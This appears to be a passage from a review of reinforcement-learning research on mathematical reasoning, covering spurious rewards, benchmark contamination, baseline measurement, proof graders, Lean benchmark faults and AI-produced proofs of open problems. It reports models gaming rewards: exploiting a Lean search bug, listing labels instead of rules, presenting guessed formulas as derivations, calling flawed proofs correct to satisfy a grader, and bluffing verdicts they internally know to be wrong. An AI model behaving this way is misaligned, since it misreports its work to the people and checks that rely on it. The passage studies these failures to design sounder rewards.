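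Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination causes the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment with long decimal arithmetic does rule out a general improvement in this model's mathematics from random rewards. But the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. Writing a program without running it may help little when the hard part is the calculation, so the explanation based on code could also account for this result. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't do by reciting stored answers, though it could still be recalling a method.

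The two explanations are compatible, and Wu and colleagues use clipping to connect them. The tokens in a memorised solution already have high probabilities, and clipping would raise them further.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified particular layers of the network as responsible for the switch to memorised answers. But it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes much of what someone arguing for contamination needs to prove, because a model could also start getting a question right by writing code or by finishing its answer.

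### Gains in other strong models

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times and found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it, the reverse of the earlier result. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They also prove a bound implying that, with their settings, the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

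The bound doesn't settle whether clipping explains the gains. Under random rewards, the ordinary signal averages zero, so much of it cancels over many solutions, while a consistent bias adds up. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise in each solution could match the accumulated noise after about 290 (17²) solutions. The repeated runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation, but they conflict with those of Shao and colleagues, and unclipped training is erratic in both studies.

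Chen and colleagues argue that the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model is on the training problems. Random rewards improved QwQ-32B, a stronger Qwen model, in early training on old AIME problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no lasting progress on the same problems. Random rewards also improved a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. It made comparable gains with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not make comparable gains.

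Their theory measures how much random rewards disrupt the push that correct solutions ought to receive. Suppose n of the G solutions in a group are correct. With true rewards, their rewards minus the group average add up to n(G − n)/G. With coin flips, the expected loss from this total, and its variance, are

- expected loss: n(G − n)/G
- variance: n(G − n)/4G.

In a group of 16 solutions, the expected loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues infer that stronger models are damaged less and are more likely to improve.

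But the expected loss equals the push from true rewards for any n, so correct solutions receive no push on average, in both strong and weak models. The formulas are also symmetrical, so a model with two correct solutions out of 16 loses as little as one with 14. The formulas help explain why training is smoother when most solutions are correct, but not why accuracy rises.

The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either, because Chen and colleagues say that both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. The model's starting score also looks low. A much smaller model trained on R1's solutions scores 84.9% with a limit of 32,768 tokens, but Chen and colleagues limited the Llama model's solutions to 8,192. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within that limit.

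None of the three explanations fits every result. There is strong direct evidence for both contamination and the habit of writing code in Qwen2.5-Math, but it remains unclear how random rewards bring them out.

### Gains measured from too low a start

Much of the improvement may have been available without training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested many models under the same conditions and measured 64.3% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues had started from 49.4%. Using the higher figure changes the results considerably:

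| Reward | Accuracy after training | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 78.5% | 14.2 points |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 12.2 points |
| Incorrect labels | 73.5% | 9.2 points |
| Random | 70.8% | 6.5 points |
| Format | 63.2% | −1.1 points |

The comparison is rough, because the trained models might also have scored higher under the other test conditions. Still, random rewards now produce less than half the gain from true answers, down from nearly three-quarters.

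The untrained model's accuracy depends heavily on its prompt. Shao and colleagues tried five prompts, and the best, a block of Latin placeholder text, raised accuracy to 68.8%, only 2 points below the model trained on random rewards. Better formatting explains little of the gain, since the share of readable answers rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%.

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the standard chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message and the model's reply begin. The base model had never trained with this template and did much better without it. Training with random rewards mostly raised its accuracy to the level it could already reach without the template.

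Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were substantially too low, and in several the trained model did worse than the starting model did when tested properly. Possible causes of the low scores include poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures and short token limits.

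Better measurement doesn't eliminate the gains from true answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning, and all scored between 76% and 80% on MATH-500. On newer problems, the picture was mixed:

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LIMR, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |
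| Oat-Zero, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
| Open Reasoner Zero, from Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% |

The first two models improved only on the older contest, while Open Reasoner Zero improved on both. Reinforcement learning can therefore help a Qwen model solve problems it has never seen.

### Earlier findings that depend on Qwen

Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. They warn that contamination could make every result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME unreliable.

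This includes the best-known result for majority voting, in which TTRL more than tripled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models and found strong gains for Qwen models but often none for others. Much of the evidence for PRIME's step rewards and Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule also comes from models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both studies compared rewards using the same starting model, but one reward may have won only because it was better at bringing out memorised solutions or useful habits.

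Memorisation affects the dispute over pass@k differently. If a base model has memorised some AIME answers, it will produce them given enough attempts, which inflates its pass@k score when k is large. The model may therefore never have been able to work out some of the problems that it seems to lose the ability to solve during training.

Evidence of collapse is more reliable than evidence of score gains. Contamination can make a useless reward look good, but it doesn't explain why a policy starts writing gibberish or giving the same answer to every problem. The experiments by Egashira and colleagues are more reliable still, because they used new arithmetic problems at every step and included OLMo as well as Qwen.

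### Controls for a real gain

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* (2026) recommends spurious rewards as a routine diagnostic. Gupta and Joshi include a spurious-reward baseline in their proposed reporting standards, along with the five other controls listed below.

| Control | What it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random-reward baseline | Gains that need no information about correctness | Coin flips produced 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained with true answers |
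| Second model family | Habits or memories peculiar to one family | Announcing the use of Python helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B and hurt Llama |
| Problems newer than the model | Contamination | LIMR gained 10.0 points on the 2024 AIME and lost 0.9 on the 2025 one |
| True reward logged beside the proxy | Overoptimisation | The fine-tuned judge's reward rose at about step 450 while GPT-4o's score did not |
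| Pass@k as well as pass@1 | Better selection among answers already within reach | DeepScaleR gained 9.0 points at k = 1 on the 2024 AIME and 0.2 at k = 10 |
| Several seeds | Luck | One model's score on the 2024 AIME can vary by up to 15 points |

The random-reward run should use the same model, prompt, algorithm and number of steps as the main experiment. Subtracting its gain from the main experiment's gain gives only a rough estimate of how much the model learned from the true reward, because both rewards may first bring out the same habits. The untrained model also needs a suitable prompt and enough tokens to finish its answers, or every training method will appear to improve it.

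A second model family doesn't help if its models learned from the first family's solutions, or if both families trained on the test problems. For small tests such as the AIME, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs with different seeds. This removes much of the random variation in testing a finished model, but not the variation from training it. Training runs without clipping gave erratic results, so developers also need to repeat the training.

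## Rewarding proofs instead of final answers (2025–2026)

A gain that passes all the controls above may still come partly from guessing. On an unfamiliar problem, a model can try candidates until one fits and get full marks against an answer key without deriving the answer. Some developers therefore reward complete proofs, using either a trained grader or a proof checker, though each has its own weaknesses.

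### Right answers by guess-and-check

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* measures how often models take such shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A solution counts as a shortcut if it replaces the derivation that the problem tests with a search, a guess or an unproved formula. Trying candidates does not count if the model covers every case or if trial is the accepted method. In one example of a shortcut, a model had to find the longest route through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It presented a formula as a known result, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and then substituted 1,038.

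In mathematics, shortcuts made up 0.5% of solutions to easy problems, 38.3% of solutions to competition problems and 41.3% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-written test. Across the three sciences, the share of correct answers that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much weaker GPT-4.1.

These rates come from a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote and never judged their own solutions. To check the panel, specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions without seeing its verdicts. The panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions.

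The study concludes that its rates are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow for every model. With these error rates, the panel would overcount whenever the true rate was below about 30%. (The false-alarm rate may be too high, because the sample deliberately included many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged.)

Checking each step would not solve the problem, because a numerical search can be done without a wrong step. An ordinary step-checker marked 15% of the correct shortcut solutions as error-free and reported errors in 53% of the sound ones.

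When the experimenters told models to give a rigorous derivation or abstain, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest wording. The share of answers that were both correct and soundly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost correct answers had come from shortcuts.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* suggests that reinforcement learning causes this behaviour, because a final-answer reward gives credit for a lucky guess but not for giving up. The paper offers this conjecture "without claiming causality" and includes no training experiment. Its comparison of successive models doesn't settle the question. Shortcuts became rarer from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 2.5 to 3.1, but Claude Opus improved up to version 4.7 and then got worse in 4.8, and the developers may have changed many things between versions.

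Gupta and Joshi describe more direct evidence from logic puzzles. Models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels for the examples. One trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Rewarding only answers can therefore teach this kind of shortcut, though nobody has shown how much of the guessing in mathematics it causes.

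### Training a grader of proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. They began with 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader learned to list a proof's faults and then give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's.

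Under this reward, a grader that gives a flawed proof a 0 earns full marks even if the faults it lists are imaginary. The team therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's verdict. The average quality of the first grader's reports, as measured by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the second grader also determined part of the reward, some of this rise could be overoptimisation.

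The team then trained a proof generator against the grader. When asked to assess its own proofs, the generator tended to call them correct even when the grader easily found errors. It therefore had to write a proof followed by an assessment of it, and its reward was

0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment).

Accuracy here is 1 minus the gap between the two scores, multiplied by the second check on the reported faults. If that check gives full marks, the rewards are:

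| Grader's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the grader detects a fatal flaw in a proof, the generator earns 0.24 for admitting the flaw and nothing for hiding it. But the self-assessment reward depends on agreement with the grader, which may be wrong. Suppose the generator has written a flawed proof that the grader would accept with probability q. Claiming that the proof is correct earns q on average, while admitting the flaw earns 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q). Admitting it earns more only if q is below one half. For any type of error that the grader usually misses, this reward trains the generator to claim that its proof is correct.

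### Using more grading to label harder proofs

The grader goes stale as the generator improves, so each round of training needs labels for new proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling as follows:

1. The grader assesses each proof many times, independently.
2. The second grader checks each report of a fault several times, and the majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring reports survive, the proof gets that lowest score. If no report of a fault survives, it gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to mathematicians.

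Grading a proof repeatedly helps with faults that the grader sometimes detects. If a single reading detects a subtle gap 10% of the time, 32 independent readings will all miss it only about 3% of the time. If the grader never detects a certain kind of gap, extra readings don't help. The proof gets a 1, and the next grader learns to accept the same mistake.

In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figure.

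| Part of the system | Hack it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Grader that reads the whole proof | Reaching a correct answer by faulty reasoning |
| Second grader | Giving the right score for imaginary faults |
| Reward for accurate self-assessment | Presenting a flawed proof as correct |
| New labels each round | Exploiting errors that an outdated grader misses |

For its hardest tests, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem and assessed each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed all 64 assessments. Mathematicians marked the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned part marks on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest in which the best human score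 was 90.

The human marking is the most important part of these results because it comes from outside the training loop. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 assessments, and the system usually identified the real faults in the proofs that fell short. The generator showed little sign of fooling its grader on these problems. The team also reports that the generator beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but its own grader marked those proofs, which favours a model trained to satisfy that grader.

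Solutions to all three contests were public before DeepSeek released the model, so DeepSeek may have trained it on some of them. The results also measure the whole system, so they don't show how much each safeguard contributed.

### What Lean guarantees

A formal proof checker such as Lean removes judgement from grading. Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which is nearly impossible to trick. But a reward also depends on the statement that the kernel receives and on the software around it, so a survey that Gupta and Joshi cite goes too far in treating proof checkers as impossible to trick.

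Formal statements of problems are easy to get wrong. Lean gives every arithmetic expression a value, so 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers, and 2/0 equals 0. A translation from English can therefore change meaning without causing an error. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes other faulty statements, including one that includes an inequality but omits the question of when the two sides are equal. Another has contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so proving it requires none of the intended mathematics.

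Automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems, including competing versions of the same collection, produced 4,833 findings. A finding can be a harmless warning, one problem can produce several, and the same fault can recur in several versions, so 4,833 is not the number of faulty problems. A program could prove that 398 of the findings reflected real defects. Half of these came from one collection, whose files introduced statements as axioms, so a model could cite a statement as its own proof.

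Some of the defects lower scores and others raise them. The team corrected by hand 20 unprovable statements that had proven faults. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then solved three of them, and another prover solved two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered the pass rate.

The two kinds of fault should also affect training differently. If a statement is impossible to prove, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. A statement with contradictory assumptions can be proved, but training then rewards the attempts in which the model notices the contradiction. JURY-RL faces the same risk because it translates problems automatically. Language models can help find mistranslations, but they raise many false alarms. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors in a test set, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

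The surrounding software can also fail. In older versions of Lean, a bug could make a search command report success without producing a proof that the kernel had accepted. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, and they don't show whether training made the model more likely to use the bug. The Lean community has since fixed the bug and released a stricter checker.

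### When an unchecked claim earns a reward

Some rewards can verify one conclusion but not its opposite. For example, a test can confirm that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) worked out when such rewards teach a model to bluff.

Suppose a model must judge a program that does have a bug. It can attempt to find an input that makes the program fail, which succeeds with probability p and then earns r. Or it can bluff by calling the program correct, which earns b every time. In a group of n answers of which k are bluffs, the average advantages (without dividing by the standard deviation) are

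- bluff: ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)
- attempt: (k/n) × (pr − b).

Training favours honest attempts when pr/b is above 1 and bluffing when it is below 1. With p = 0.4, r = 1 and b = 0.5, the ratio is 0.8. In an evenly split group, bluffs then average 0.05 above the group's mean reward and attempts 0.05 below it. Raising r to 1.5 raises the ratio to 1.2 and puts attempts 0.05 above the mean and bluffs 0.05 below.

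They tested this rule on logic puzzles, programs and GSM8K, using small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, "I don't know" earned the guaranteed reward, so a model could fail by no longer attempting the problems. With p measured before training, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed on any task.

Runs that started with a ratio slightly below 1 could recover, because practice raised the success rate. In four runs on the logic puzzles that started at 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48%, then climbed to between 68% and 85%. By the end, the success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which put the ratio above 1. Control runs gave rewards at random with the same average, so better attempts received no extra reward, and every control run collapsed. The race in the title is between attempts improving and bluffs crowding them out.

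Rewarding attempts too heavily also does harm. After training at a ratio of 3, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%. Bottman and Oblomkov propose rewarding attempts generously at first, with a working checker, and reducing the reward once the success rate has risen. In three runs on harder puzzles, at least 67% of verdicts from a model trained this way were honest throughout. Without the generous phase, the share fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

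A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activations before training, could still separate the two kinds of puzzle after the model had collapsed to giving the same verdict on both. The model apparently still represented the difference, which is why the paper describes the behaviour as bluffing and not as a loss of ability.

Most of the thresholds rest on one or two runs, and the experiments did not include Lean or the grading of written proofs. The analysis is still somewhat reassuring about Lean, because a reward given only for proofs the checker accepts has b = 0, so this kind of bluff gets no reward. In the logic puzzles, models trained with such a reward gave honest verdicts 90% to 99.5% of the time. The risk arises when a developer adds partial credit for something nobody checks.

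### Open problems as evidence of ability

Unsolved problems offer a test with no answer key or published solution to memorise. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

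Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Most experts had believed the conjecture, so a model that repeated the prevailing view would have been wrong. The proof uses existing algebraic number theory, which specialists had not expected to be relevant to this question.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the problem concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers. The proofs establish that any formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n × n grid needs a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in n. Anthropic's lower bound on that number grows like exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant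 c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any polynomial, which grows only like exp(c log n).

Both proofs come with Lean versions. Anthropic's has roughly 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Checking that a formal statement matches its intended meaning is much easier here than in training data, because an expert needs to read only the final statement and its definitions. A training set may contain thousands of automatically translated statements that nobody has read.

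Even an open problem has to be stated accurately. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, settled a weaker version of another Erdős problem than the one Erdős had intended. The mistake was noticed only because Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Memorised answers and lucky final numbers cannot explain these results. The results are closer to pass@k than to pass@1. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and one success is little evidence of how often the model fails. The failure rate matters less in research than on a test, because one valid proof settles the question however many attempts came before it.

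It is unclear how much self-training or proof-based rewards contributed to these results. OpenAI says the unit distance result came from a general-purpose reasoning model with no mathematics-specific training or special system for searching through proof strategies. It published the proof and a shortened version of the model's reasoning, but not the training data or rewards. For a larger set of results in October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an internal frontier model and links to Lean proofs and research details. Anthropic credits its VP ≠ VNP proof to an internal research version of Claude, which also wrote the paper and the Lean code, and says its own researchers helped with the presentation. Neither company explains in these announcements how it rewarded mathematical reasoning during training. DeepSeek published its method in detail, but its reported results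 are on contest problems.
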